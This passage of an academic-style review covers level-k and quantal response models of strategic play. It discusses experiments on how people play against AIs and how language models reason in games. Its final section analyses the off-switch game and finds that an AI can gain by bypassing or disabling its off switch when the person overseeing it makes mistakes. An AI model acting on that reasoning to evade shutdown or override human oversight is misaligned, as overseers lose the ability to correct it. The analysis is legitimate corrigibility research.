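Level-k is harder to apply to repeated games, especially the prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so players at every level above 0 defect and nobody can tell those levels apart. Gill and Rosokha avoided this problem in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (October 2026) by applying levels to a person's plan for the whole repeated game.

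The data came from 394 students at Purdue University, who each played 25 repeated games with randomly changing partners. If both players defected, each earned 25 points that round. If both cooperated, each earned 32, 40 or 48, depending on the group. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator earned 12. After each round there was a 75 percent chance of another, so a game lasted four rounds on average.

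Before each game, students chose one of ten plans, such as always defecting or copying the partner's last move. In the first and last games, they also stated how likely they thought others were to choose each plan, and were paid for accuracy.

Level 0 picks one of the ten plans at random, so a level-1 student should think all ten equally likely, and a level-2 student should expect the plans a level-1 student would choose. Gill and Rosokha allowed for errors in both beliefs and choices, up to a payoff loss of about 11 or 12 percent. They set this tolerance to maximise the number of students who fitted exactly one level.

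| Beliefs and choice fit | First game | Last game |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 only | 14.7% | 7.6% |
| Level 2 only | 20.1% | 32.7% |
| Both levels | 34.5% | 25.6% |
| Neither level | 30.7% | 34.1% |

Gill and Rosokha assigned students who fitted both level 1 and level 2 to whichever level matched their beliefs more closely. Under this classification, the share at level 1 fell from 42 percent in the first game to 29 percent in the last, and the share at level 2 rose from 28 to 37 percent.

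Among students who fitted exactly one level, those who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of visual puzzles were 9 percentage points more likely to be level 2. Those who had played the earlier games were 22 percentage points more likely to be level 2.

The effect of experience may not reflect deeper reasoning. When cooperation pays little, a student who always defects because she expects everyone else to defect can count as level 2. But everyone always defecting is also a Nash equilibrium, and she could have learned to expect it by watching partners defect in 24 earlier games. This kind of learning can't explain the link with cognitive ability as easily, since Gill and Rosokha found no sign that the link differed between the first game and the last.

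A model with only levels 1 and 2 leaves out about a third of students, and this group did not shrink even after 24 games of practice. When cooperation paid most, 73 percent of the group chose a plan for the first game that starts by defecting, compared with 33 percent when cooperation paid least, the opposite of the pattern expected from the incentives. This is partly a result of how students were sorted, because those who chose sensible plans were more likely to fit one of the levels.

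### A program that tracks a person's level

The students in Bonn faced a random opponent each round. People who face the same opponent every round also have to avoid being predictable, which Selten and Chmura suggest could push them closer to equilibrium play. In matching pennies with equal prizes, equilibrium play means choosing each side half the time, independently of earlier rounds.

People find it hard to avoid patterns in their choices. In the 1950s, Claude Shannon and David Hagelbarger at Bell Labs built machines that looked for these patterns, and Hagelbarger's won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds, or 53 percent. *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that looks for levels of reasoning instead.

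In this version of the game, the person wins a coin if she and the program pick the same side, and loses one if they don't. A level-0 person expects the program to repeat its last choice, so she picks that side. A level-0 program expects her to repeat her own last choice, so it picks the other side. A level-1 person anticipates this and switches from her last choice, and so on. After four levels the choices repeat.

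The program estimates how likely a person is to be at each level and how likely she is to change level after a win or a loss, and it updates these estimates by Bayes' rule every round. It then favours the side she is less likely to pick, with some randomness to make its rule harder to work out.

Thirty volunteers each played 150 rounds against the level-tracking program and 150 against a program that chose at random. They faced the two programs in random order and did not know that they differed. The level-tracking program finished ahead of 27 of the 30 volunteers. Against the random program, people roughly broke even on average, which is the expected result in this game whenever either side chooses at random.

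A program with only a 55 or 56 percent chance of winning each round, whoever it played, would be ahead of about nine people in ten after 150 rounds. So most of the volunteers were predictable enough to lose, but each choice may still have been quite hard to predict.

Tian and colleagues also ran the program against simulated players that followed their model exactly. The program did only slightly better against them than it had against real people, which the researchers took as indirect evidence that the model captures something important about how people decide.

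But in any one round, the four levels make only two predictions. After a win, levels 0 and 3 both repeat their last choice, while levels 1 and 2 switch. After a loss, levels 0 and 1 switch, while levels 2 and 3 repeat. A program that just tracked how often someone repeats or switches after winning and losing, with no theory of reasoning, might have done as well. Tian and colleagues did not test one, so their result is better evidence that people fall into patterns than that they reason in levels.

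## Do people play differently when the opponent is an AI?

Nearly all the estimates of precision (λ) and levels of reasoning so far come from people playing other people. Using them to predict play against an AI assumes that people treat it much as they would treat a human opponent. But people might care less about an AI's earnings, choose more or less carefully against it, or expect it to reason further than a person would.

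### What each change does to a fitted model

In a level-k or cognitive hierarchy (CH) model, a person's estimated level can rise because she expects a more sophisticated opponent, even though her reasoning ability has not improved.

Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) assumes correct beliefs, so a modeller who uses it will misread a mistaken belief about the AI as a change in λ. In matching pennies with the 320-cent prize, a row player with a λ of 0.05 picks Top 82 percent of the time in QRE. If she learns that her opponent is an AI and expects it to play Left at the Nash frequency, she picks Top only half the time. A modeller who assumes that her beliefs have not changed would conclude that her λ had fallen to zero, although it is still 0.05.

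If a player cares less about an AI opponent than a human one, her payoffs change. Researchers usually fit these models to money alone, so giving money away looks like a mistake. When she stops giving it away, her choices seem more precise.

A real change in precision changes λ directly in QRE, while in plain CH it changes the estimated share of people at level 0.

### Expecting a better reasoner

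Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play the two-thirds guessing contest for a £3 prize. Each student played once against two other students and once against ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. The average guess was 29 against people and 23 against the AIs (p = 0.004).

Most of the difference came from students who guessed zero, the Nash equilibrium. Three did so against people and 11 against the AIs. Without the zeros, the averages were 30.5 against people and 27.2 against the AIs. In a three-player contest, players at levels 1, 2 and 3 should guess about 29, 16 and 9, so zero is far below what one more level of reasoning would produce. A level-k model would therefore fit these data better if a small group switched to equilibrium play than if everyone's level rose slightly.

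Barak and Costa-Gomes attribute the shift mainly to the 12 students they classed as having high reasoning ability. These students had found the winning strategy in a two-player contest, responded correctly to known guesses, and acted consistently with their own predictions. They were more likely than the others to guess zero against the AIs (36 percent versus 10 percent, p = 0.066), but they made only 36 percent of all zero guesses.

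When asked to explain their choice, six of the 11 said the AIs could reason their way to zero. Four said they expected the AIs to cooperate by choosing zero, so that everyone would share the prize. A level-k model would treat these four as very deep reasoners, although their belief was about the AIs' goals, not how deeply the AIs could reason.

Both AIs in fact guessed 50. If a student guesses x, the target is then 2(x + 100)/9. For any x below 50, this is less than the halfway point between x and 50, so the student is closer to the target and wins. At x = 0, for example, the target is 22.2, which is 22.2 away from the student and 27.8 away from the AIs. Overestimating the AIs therefore never made a student lose. The same is true for any number above zero that both AIs guess, because the lower guess always wins. Overestimating them could have made a student lose if their guesses had differed.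 For example, if they had guessed 20 and 50, a student who guessed zero would have lost to the AI that guessed 20.

The students always played against people first, so some may have thought about the game for longer by the time they faced the AIs. In three of the four sessions, they had played several similar contests before the one against people. The gap in average guesses in those sessions was only 4.1 points and could have been due to chance (p = 0.153), though the share of zero guesses still rose from 5.6 to 16.7 percent.

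Experiments that tell people exactly what they are facing give stronger evidence that beliefs matter. In *Measuring higher-order rationality with belief control*, Chen, Fong and Lin (2023) told people they were playing against fully rational computers. People showed higher levels of reasoning than they did against other people. So at least some people who stop after a step or two against another person could reason further, but don't because they doubt that the other person will.

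In *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, March (2019) reviewed 90 experiments with computer players and found that the effect of removing doubt about the opponent depends heavily on the game. In an experimental asset market, mispricing fell by half when a trader knew that all the others were computers following the equilibrium strategy, but removing doubt made little difference in auctions. In a coordination game studied by Hanaki and colleagues, people chose more efficiently with a computer partner, but mainly if they scored high on cognitive ability, much as in the guessing contest.

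Believing that a computer might be present can change how people play, even when everyone is human. Farjam and Kirchkamp told some traders that computers might be in their market and told others that there were none. All the traders were human, but price bubbles were smaller in the group that thought computers might be present.

In most of the experiments March reviewed, researchers told people in detail how the computer would play. Nobody can describe a chatbot's play in that detail, so people have to rely on their general impression of AI.

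### Caring less about the opponent's payoff

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) asked people both what they would do and what they expected their opponent to do. Participants played a game once, against either a person or an AI that they were told was being developed to reason like humans. The AI's choices copied human play, so the two groups differed mainly in what they thought they were facing.

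In the trust game, the first player can either end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between 70 points for each player and 100 for herself with nothing for the first player. In the other three games, both players choose at the same time.

| Game | Expected cooperation from a person | Expected cooperation from an AI | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI |
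|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

People expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from a person, but they cooperated less with the AI in the three games where they could gain by exploiting a cooperative partner. In the stag hunt, where cooperating is also the selfish choice if the partner cooperates, the difference was not significant.

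The trust game is the most convincing of the four because the second player already knows what the first one did. Her beliefs about how the opponent reasons cannot affect which option pays her more. (The differences in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken are less certain. They passed a one-sided test but would narrowly miss the usual threshold in a two-sided one.)

A modeller could easily mistake selfishness for precision in these results. A modeller who assumed that second players cared only about their own points would treat cooperating as a 30-point mistake, which the logit rule never predicts more than half the time. Because 75 percent cooperated with people, the best-fitting λ against people would be zero. Against the AI it would be about 0.022 per point. The modeller would conclude that people choose at random against each other and more carefully against machines.

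Suppose instead that λ is 0.05 in both cases and that second players put some weight on the other player's points. A weight of about three-quarters for a person and one-quarter for an AI reproduces both cooperation rates. Other values of λ would also reproduce them with different weights, so this one game shows that people cared less about the AI, but it doesn't show how precisely they chose.

Public goods games help separate mistakes from concern for others. Each player can keep her money or put it into a common pot, which benefits the group but leaves her with less. March reports that contributions are around 50 percent lower when the other players are computers whose choices are fixed in advance. No other player gains from these contributions, so researchers usually attribute the remaining ones to confusion. On that reading, contributions in games with computers show roughly how much people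 give by mistake, and the additional contributions in human groups reflect how much they care about one another.

How people play also depends on who receives the computer's earnings. Yamakawa and Okano found that people contributed more when some participants received the computers' earnings. People may therefore be more generous to an AI that negotiates for another customer than to one whose winnings go to nobody. In an assistance game, the AI's payoff is the person's own, so facing an AI can change only the person's beliefs and precision.

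### Repeated play with an AI

Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, tested a much newer AI, GPT-5.2, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with 234 participants. Each participant played seven games, and each game had an 80 percent chance of continuing after every round. Players earned 30 points each if both cooperated and 17 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the other earned nothing.

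People cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49 percent of rounds without chat, and in 84 percent when they could exchange messages with it before each game. Chatting before every round made almost no further difference. With chat before every round, people cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI than with another person, although this gap was only borderline significant and faded in the last three games.

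This is consistent with the results of Karpus and colleagues. A selfish person has good reason to cooperate in a repeated game if her partner will retaliate, and GPT-5.2 mostly copied its partner's last move. Against a partner that does this, always cooperating earns an average of 150 points per game and always defecting earns 105. Yet Anwar and Georgalos estimate that 40 percent of the people who could not chat always defected. Selfishness alone can't explain this, because defecting cost them money. They may have expected the AI to defect whatever they did, and a wrong belief was expensive here, unlike in the guessing contest. People seem to have partly corrected this belief with experience, since the share of rounds in which both sides cooperated rose from 34 percent in the first three games to 52 percent in the last three.

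People also seemed to follow different strategies with human and AI partners. With chat before every round, an estimated 40 percent copied a human partner's last move and 15 percent cooperated unconditionally. With the AI, an estimated zero percent copied its last move and 40 percent cooperated unconditionally. But these estimates are unreliable, because the two strategies differ only after someone has defected, and only 16 percent of rounds with the AI came after a defection.

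The experiment had no group in which people played each other without chat, so it can't show whether people cooperate less with an AI than with a person when they can't talk to their partner. GPT-5.2 also behaved differently from the human partners. It opened by cooperating almost every time and wrote long messages about strategy. People may have been responding to that behavior rather than to the fact that their partner was an AI.

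In *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi kept the opponents' behaviour more alike. Their game has two players with two actions each, and in equilibrium each player picks one action a third of the time and the other two-thirds. Player 1's biggest prize comes from the action she should pick often, and Player 2's from the action she should pick rarely. To do well, Player 2 has to resist the action with the biggest prize and think about what her opponent expects.

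In Lyon, 64 people played 100 rounds against each of two human opponents. In Trento, 76 people played 100 rounds against each of two learning algorithms, and knew they were playing algorithms that adapted to their choices. One algorithm responded to how often the person had chosen each action, and the other also took into account how its own choices affected the person. Griessinger and colleagues set the parameters of both algorithms to the average values they had estimated from the players in Lyon.

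They classified people by the same kinds of learning, with a lowest level for those who learn only from their own rewards. These are not the levels of level-k, and they did not predict how strategically people played one-shot games. The mix of levels and the points people earned were similar in the two cities. Learning tended to be more sophisticated against the algorithms, but this was clear only among the more sophisticated half of those in the Player 1 role. This is weak evidence that people think harder against a machine, because it compares students in two different countries and covers only part of the sample.

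The role people played made a clearer difference. People playing as Player 1 played closer to equilibrium and earned more against the simpler algorithm than against the more sophisticated one. For people playing as Player 2, the choice of algorithm made no detectable difference. Changing the opponent may therefore change the model fitted to one role but not the other.

### Does precision change?

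The most direct evidence on precision comes from Anwar and Georgalos, who estimated how often people departed from the strategy they seemed to be following. With chat before every round, the rate was 10.0 percent with the AI and 9.2 percent with a person, a difference that could be due to chance. With the AI and no chat, it was 16.5 percent, so being able to talk seems to matter more than whether the partner is an AI or a person. This error rate is not quite λ, because it treats small and large mistakes alike. It also counts people as making errors if their real strategy was not among the six in the analysis.

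Barak and Costa-Gomes also had their students play a contest against eight computer players whose guesses were shown on the screen. The students had a calculator, and 82 percent gave a best response. This suggests that most of them could respond accurately once they knew their opponents' guesses, and that much of the variation in their guesses against people and AIs came from uncertainty about the opponent.

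A proper test of precision (λ) would tell people exactly what the opponent will do, vary how much a mistake lowers their payoff, and otherwise change only whether the opponent is a person or an AI. None of these experiments did all three. They can separate beliefs from social preferences fairly well, but they give little basis for choosing a different λ when the opponent is an AI.

Most of the AI opponents in these studies are also old. March's review lists a 2018 study by Griessinger and colleagues with adaptive computer players, so their data may well predate modern chatbots, and the AI in the experiments by Karpus and colleagues only imitated human choices. ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 were already dated when students played against them in the guessing contest in April 2024. Anwar and Georgalos used a newer model, a version of GPT-5.2 from December 2025. People who now use far more capable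 systems every day may expect much stronger play from an AI than those students did, so the results about beliefs are probably the most outdated.

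## Can one solution concept describe both human and AI players?

A modeller who wants to predict how a person and an AI will play a game has to describe both players. Using one solution concept for both would be convenient, perhaps with higher precision or more steps of reasoning for the AI. Researchers have estimated reasoning levels and precision for many language models, and in October 2026 Zhao and colleagues proposed a new equilibrium meant to cover people, AIs and mixtures of the two.

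### Levels of reasoning in language models

Barak and Costa-Gomes found that ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 both guessed 50 in the two-thirds guessing contest. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) tested five newer models, which according to HSE University included ChatGPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Teo (2026) reports in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* that the newer models guessed around 18, compared with 37 for people. The winning number against people who average 37 is two-thirds of that, or about 25, so the newer models guessed as if people reasoned further than they do.

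In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) changed only the description of the opponents, and 21 of 28 models guessed lower against AIs than against humans. Among those 21, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median guess fell from 20 to zero. Kim calls this a sign of self-awareness, but a model could do the same if it had only learned that AIs tend to guess lower than people. Either way, the same model looks like level 2 or 3 against people and plays the Nash equilibrium against other AIs.

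The estimated level also depends on the model and the game. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Kader and Lee, 2024) found that models trained to reason at length played one to two levels above standard ones. In the 11–20 game, *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024) found that some models played two levels below people, and that larger models were not reliably more human-like than smaller ones.

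In many games, researchers cannot tell whether a player reasons at a high level, because several levels lead to the same choice. For example, when two players divide a pool of items, a level-1 player asks for whatever a level-0 player would leave, so a level-2 player asks for the same items as the level-0 player. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, designed four games in which each level leads to a different choice, up to level 9 or 10.

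In one of them, five players sit in a ring and each asks for a number from 1 to 20. Each player receives her number, plus 10 if it is exactly 3 below her left neighbour's, and plus 3 if it is exactly 7 above her right neighbour's. If level 0 asks for 20, levels 1 to 9 ask for 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13. Because the sequence sometimes jumps upwards, a model cannot get the right answer by subtracting the same amount at each step.

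When the prompt gave the opponent's level, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and DeepSeek v4 Pro chose the right action in 71 to 93 percent of trials, depending on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 41 to 54 percent, mostly because it stopped one step short, though its individual best responses were nearly always correct. These models can therefore follow a chain of up to ten steps, compared with the about four that people reach in experiments.

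They did worse when they had to work out the opponent's level from 30 of its past choices. Accuracy was still above 80 percent in a modified 11–20 game but below 3 percent in a demand game. In the demand game, two players each ask for 1 to 20 points, and both get their request if the total is at most 20. Otherwise, the player who asked for less gets 80 percent of that request and the other gets nothing.

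Part of this failure may come from the scoring. Zhang and Sarkar generated the past choices by quantal response, so even at the highest precision they used, a level-1 opponent asks for 19 only about 41 percent of the time and asks for less otherwise. They count 18 as the right reply, which it would be against someone who always asks for 19. Against the noisy opponent, 18 earns 5.9 points on average and 15 earns 10.5, so a model that responded well to the choices it saw would have counted as wrong.

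Teo tested whether Qwen 2.5 models, a 2024 family, change their play within a game, using sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In each of ten rounds, four players divide 20 tokens between themselves and a common pot, and each token in the pot pays each player 0.4. People typically contribute about half at first and then less and less. The models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every size. The models gave more when the prompt described a game with no fixed end, but they kept giving in a round that the prompt identified as the last.

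Teo concludes that the models retrieve a level that suits the type of game and then keep it, without updating their beliefs or reasoning backwards from the end. But "level" is a loose term here, because contributing loses money whatever the others do, so every level above 0 should contribute nothing. Not all language models play this way. Teo cites a 2026 benchmark of 25 models by Affonso, in which models switched to defecting in the last round of a finite game.

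### Precision in language models

In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) corrected a benchmark they had released in March 2026. In the first version, they estimated the precision λ for seven language models and compared the results with human estimates. They have withdrawn that comparison, partly because λ depends on the units of the payoffs.

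They also found that when some models used up their output limit on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, the software recorded a default move. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, 78 percent of Kimi K2's answers were empty, and the software counted each one as a defection, which made the model look shrewd about when to defect.

The corrected estimates for a bluffing game range from 0.53 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.11 for GPT-4o-mini. In the prisoner's dilemma, every usable estimate is zero, which would mean the models chose at random, but they cooperated 85 to 99.5 percent of the time. The payoff formula that Pechon-Elkins and Chun used mostly favours defecting, so cooperation counts as error and the estimates fall to zero, as they do in the trust game when a modeller mistakes people's generosity for error.

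Another difficulty, specific to AI, is that a language model has a temperature setting that controls how random its output is. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model answers with a single word and follows the logit rule with precision λ. At temperature T, the software in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results, which changes the precision to λ/T. Halving the temperature therefore doubles the estimated λ, although the model's ability to analyze the game has not changed.

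λ did not help much with prediction either. In the bluffing game, each player gets a secret number from 1 to 6 and claims a number at least that high, which the opponent may challenge. For every model with reliable data, a single fitted bluffing rate predicted new games at least as well as quantal response equilibrium (QRE). Claude Haiku bluffed more often as its secret number rose from 1 to 3, the opposite of what equilibrium play requires. Bluffing also depended on the wording. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun described the same payoffs in plainer terms, GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate rose from 8 percent to about 66 percent, while Claude Haiku's stayed near 59 percent. A λ estimated under one description may therefore not apply under another.

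### Programs that describe people and language models

Economists designed levels and precision to describe people, so these measures may miss what is distinctive about a language model. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) instead used an automated search to find descriptions of behavior. They started from an earlier experiment in which 411 people played 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 bots whose patterns an attentive player could exploit. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 and GPT OSS 120B play the same bots.

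Both Gemini models and GPT-5.1 beat the bots with fixed patterns more often than people did, mainly because they found the patterns sooner. By the end of a game, people were winning about as often as these models. GPT OSS 120B, a smaller model, got worse as the game went on.

The search used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites short programs and keeps the ones that score well. Here, programs were scored on simplicity and on how accurately they predicted a player's next move. For people and for all four language models, the best programs predicted better than an extended version of the experience-weighted attraction learning model. They also did at least as well as a neural network.

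Wang and colleagues then compared the simplest programs that predicted almost as well as the best ones. The programs that predict people, the Gemini models and GPT-5.1 all have two parts. The first part tracks each move's average score, given what both players did in the previous round. The programs differ in the second part, which forecasts the opponent's next move. The human program counts how often the opponent has played each move overall. The Gemini programs count how often each move has followed each previous move, and the GPT-5.1 program uses an even larger table. If a bot usually cycled through rock, paper and scissors, the human program would count all three moves as equally common, while the Gemini programs would detect the cycle.

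All of these programs are level 1, because none allows for an opponent who is trying to predict the player. The stronger language models therefore seem to have won by keeping a more detailed record of the opponent rather than by reasoning more steps ahead. Part of their advantage may be memory, since people saw only the latest result on screen, while the models seem to have had the earlier rounds in their prompts.

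Wang and colleagues also refitted each program's parameters to the other players' choices. Even then, the human program predicted the language models less well than their own programs did, and the language models' programs predicted people less well than the human program did. At least in this game, changing the parameter values was not enough to make a good model of a person equally good at predicting an AI. However, the programs are only candidate explanations, and the human one describes an average player.

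### Correlated quantal response equilibrium

Zhao and colleagues looked for a single framework that could cover both human and AI players. They started from correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. In his setup, a mediator draws a pair of actions from a known joint distribution and privately recommends one action to each player. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if neither player can gain by disobeying when the other obeys. At a traffic light, for example, one driver sees green and the other sees red, and both do best to obey. If each driver instead tossed a coin to decide whether to go, they would sometimes crash.

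Let ρ(a, b) be the probability that the mediator recommends a to the first player and b to the second, and let u(a, b) be the first player's payoff. For every recommendation a and every alternative a′, a correlated equilibrium requires

Σ_b ρ(a, b)[u(a′, b) − u(a, b)] ≤ 0,

and the same for the second player. These conditions are called obedience constraints. The left-hand side is the average gain from disobeying a recommendation, multiplied by how often the mediator makes it.

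Real players do not meet these constraints exactly, so correlated QRE replaces the zero with a slack, a nonnegative limit on this gain. Each action of each player has its own slack. In the 320-cent matching pennies game, the 16 percent of column players who chose Left each gave up 36.8 cents on average. To allow this, the slack for Left must be at least 0.16 × 36.8, or 5.9 cents.

Many joint distributions usually satisfy the loosened constraints. Correlated QRE selects the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one closest to making every combination of actions equally likely. The result is a correlated equilibrium if all the slacks are zero, and it makes every combination equally likely if they are large enough.

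For any given slacks there is exactly one such distribution. At least one distribution always satisfies the constraints, because every Nash equilibrium does so even with zero slack. Two different distributions cannot tie for the highest entropy, because the constraints are linear, so an equal mixture of the two would also be allowed and would have higher entropy than either. Logit QRE, by contrast, can have several solutions at the same λ. But the theory does not determine the slacks, so Zhao and colleagues choose the ones that best fit the choices they want to explain.

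### Does it fit better?

Zhao and colleagues had gpt-4o, gpt-4.1, gpt-5 and the mini version of each play the 12 two-by-two games that Selten and Chmura's students had played in Bonn, and collected 201,600 decisions. They measured fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted and observed frequencies match exactly.

| Players | Correlated QRE | Logit QRE |
|---|---|---|
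| Two people | 0.0040 | 0.0093 |
| Two AIs | 0.235 | 0.243 |
| A person and an AI | 0.100 | 0.089 |

Correlated QRE reduces the divergence by 57 percent for people and by 3 percent for pairs of AIs. For a person paired with an AI, logit QRE's divergence is 11 percent lower than correlated QRE's.

The 57 percent difference is small in absolute terms because both models fit people closely. A divergence of 0.0093 means that logit QRE gives the observed outcomes about 0.9 percent less probability, on average, than a perfect fit would. With correlated QRE the shortfall is 0.4 percent. Both models fit pairs of AIs much less well, with a shortfall of about 21 percent, far more than chance variation in the samples could explain.

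Correlated QRE also has more freedom to fit the data. A two-by-two game has four possible outcomes, whose probabilities must add up to 1, so there are only three numbers to match. The full model has four slacks. Zhao and colleagues also report simpler versions for the human games:

| Model | Numbers fitted per game | Mean divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0 | 0.0847 |
| Logit QRE | 1 | 0.0093 |
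| Correlated QRE, one slack for everyone | 1 | 0.0072 |
| Correlated QRE, one slack per player | 2 | 0.0057 |
| Correlated QRE, one slack per action | 4 | 0.0040 |

The fairest comparison is between correlated QRE and logit QRE, which each have one fitted number. Correlated QRE has the lower average score, but it fits better in only six games, while logit QRE fits better in five and they tie in one. Zhao and colleagues calculated all these scores on the same choices they used to set the parameters. They did not test whether slacks from one game predict choices in another, which would be hard with a separate slack for every action.

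Even with its four slacks, the model cannot match some results that logit QRE comes close to. In the 320-cent game, about 81 percent of outcomes should be Top-Right and 3 percent Bottom-Right, given how often people chose each action. If a distribution makes Top-Right more common than Bottom-Right, moving a little probability from Top-Right to Bottom-Right makes the distribution more even, which raises its entropy. The row player then has less reason to disobey, because Bottom is her better action against Right. The column player still has no reason to disobey a recommendation of Right, as long as it comes with Top more often than with Bottom. The model therefore cannot predict that Top-Right is more common than Bottom-Right.

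The constraints allow this shift to continue until the two outcomes are equally common, so correlated QRE never predicts Top-Right more often than Bottom-Right in this game. It therefore predicts Top less than 64 percent of the time for any values of the slacks, while logit QRE can predict it up to about 85 percent of the time and people chose Top 96 percent of the time. Correlated QRE does not include all of logit QRE's predictions, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as a generalisation of QRE.

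Correlated QRE's small advantage over logit QRE for pairs of AIs depends on games 1 and 7, where it gained most. These are strategically the same game with different amounts added to the payoffs. Across the other ten games, logit QRE fits slightly better on average.

This advantage is also unlikely to come from correlation between the players. Zhao and colleagues sent each decision to a language model as a separate request, with no history, no shared signal and no information about which model it was playing. The two AIs had no way to coordinate, so any dependence between their choices would have to come from chance or details of the prompts.

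Correlated QRE did better in larger games. In seven games with three to seven actions per player, it fitted better for 111 of 147 pairings of AI models, and logit QRE fitted better for 24. But correlated QRE has ten slacks in a game with five actions per player, whereas logit QRE has only λ. Correlated QRE also fitted better for all 56 combinations of models in a three-player game, where the prompt showed each model only its own payoffs, so no model could work out what the others were likely to do. Logit QRE assumes that players predict one another correctly, so its poor fit in that game is not surprising.

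Some of logit QRE's wins came from the strongest models. In one game with three actions per player, when gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini played each other or themselves, 98 to 99 percent of outcomes were the game's only Nash equilibrium in fixed choices. Logit QRE can match this with a very high λ, while correlated QRE spreads some probability over other outcomes. Plain Nash equilibrium already describes such players well in such a game.

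The results for a person and an AI are weak evidence of how the two would play together, because no person played against an AI. Zhao and colleagues multiplied how often the Bonn students chose each action, over 200 rounds against other students, by how often an AI chose each action in one-shot play. Neither side was responding to the other, so there is no reason to expect any equilibrium between them. Multiplying the frequencies also makes the two sides' choices independent, which suits logit QRE. The version of logit QRE in this comparison gives the person and the AI the same λ. Zhao and colleagues did not include a version with a separate λ for each, which would be the obvious candidate for a mixed pair and would still need only half as many fitted numbers as correlated QRE.

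## Does an AI still defer to a person who makes mistakes?

An AI can use a model of a person to predict what she will do and to decide how much say to give her, for example whether to let her switch it off. Researchers usually study this with assistance games, where the AI shares the person's payoff. In the best-known result, such an AI never gains by disabling its off switch if the person is rational, but sometimes gains if she makes mistakes.

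### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed a very small version of the problem. An AI is considering an action that is worth U to the person, where U may be positive or negative. She knows U but can't write it down for the AI, which has only a probability distribution over it. The AI moves first and has three options:

- act at once, bypassing the person, which yields U;
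- switch itself off, which yields 0;
- propose the action and wait, after which she either allows it, for U, or presses the off switch, for 0.

Let π(U) be the probability that she allows an action worth U. The AI's incentive to defer is the expected payoff from waiting minus that of the better alternative:

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}.

If the AI expects the action to do good, its alternative to waiting is to act. Waiting then changes the outcome only when the person presses the switch, so Δ is the harm she prevents minus the good she blocks. A rational person presses it only when U is negative, so she never blocks anything good. If the AI expects harm, its alternative to waiting is to switch itself off. Waiting then changes the outcome only when she allows the action, which a rational person never does if U is negative. In both cases Δ can't be negative, and it is positive whenever the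 AI thinks U could have either sign.

The proof works only if her choice depends on U. If lightning hit the switch with some fixed probability, the expected payoff from waiting would be a weighted average of the payoffs from acting and switching off, which is never higher than the larger of the two.

The person moves last and knows U, so her beliefs about the AI don't matter, and the logit choice rule is enough to describe her mistakes.

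### A person who is usually right

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting yields 4 on average. Waiting for a rational person yields 7, because she allows the good action and stops the bad one.

If she is right with probability s, waiting gives 0.7 × 10s − 0.3 × 10(1 − s), or 10s − 3. This is more than 4 only if s is above 0.7. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the AI should defer only if the person is right more often than the AI's own best guess.

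Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the logit rule with a parameter β that measures noise, so their β is 1/λ. The person is then right with probability 1/(1 + exp(−10/β)), which exceeds 0.7 if β is below about 11.8. The more confident the AI is, the less noise it can accept:

| AI's confidence that the action is good | Gain from deferring to a rational person | Deferring to a logit person pays if β is below |
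|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 | 24.7 |
| 70% | 3 | 11.8 |
| 90% | 1 | 4.6 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 2.2 |

An AI that is certain of U gains nothing by deferring even to a rational person, so any chance that the person will make a mistake is enough to make it stop deferring. This sometimes seems right, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

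They also solved the case where the AI's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|Pr(C).

Here π′(U) is how steeply her probability of allowing the action rises with its value U, and C is the event that she overrides the AI's best guess. The first term is the benefit of overrides that respond to U, and it grows with the AI's uncertainty. The second term is what the AI would expect to lose if she overrode it equally often but at random.

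Making an AI more uncertain than its evidence warrants can lower the payoff. If an AI that is right 70 percent of the time believes it is right only 50 percent of the time, it will defer to someone who is right 60 percent of the time, and get an average payoff of 3 instead of the 4 it would get by acting on its own judgment. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the payoff was highest when the AI's uncertainty matched its evidence, and excess uncertainty reduced the payoff more when the AI had more actions to choose from.

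### Other kinds of mistake

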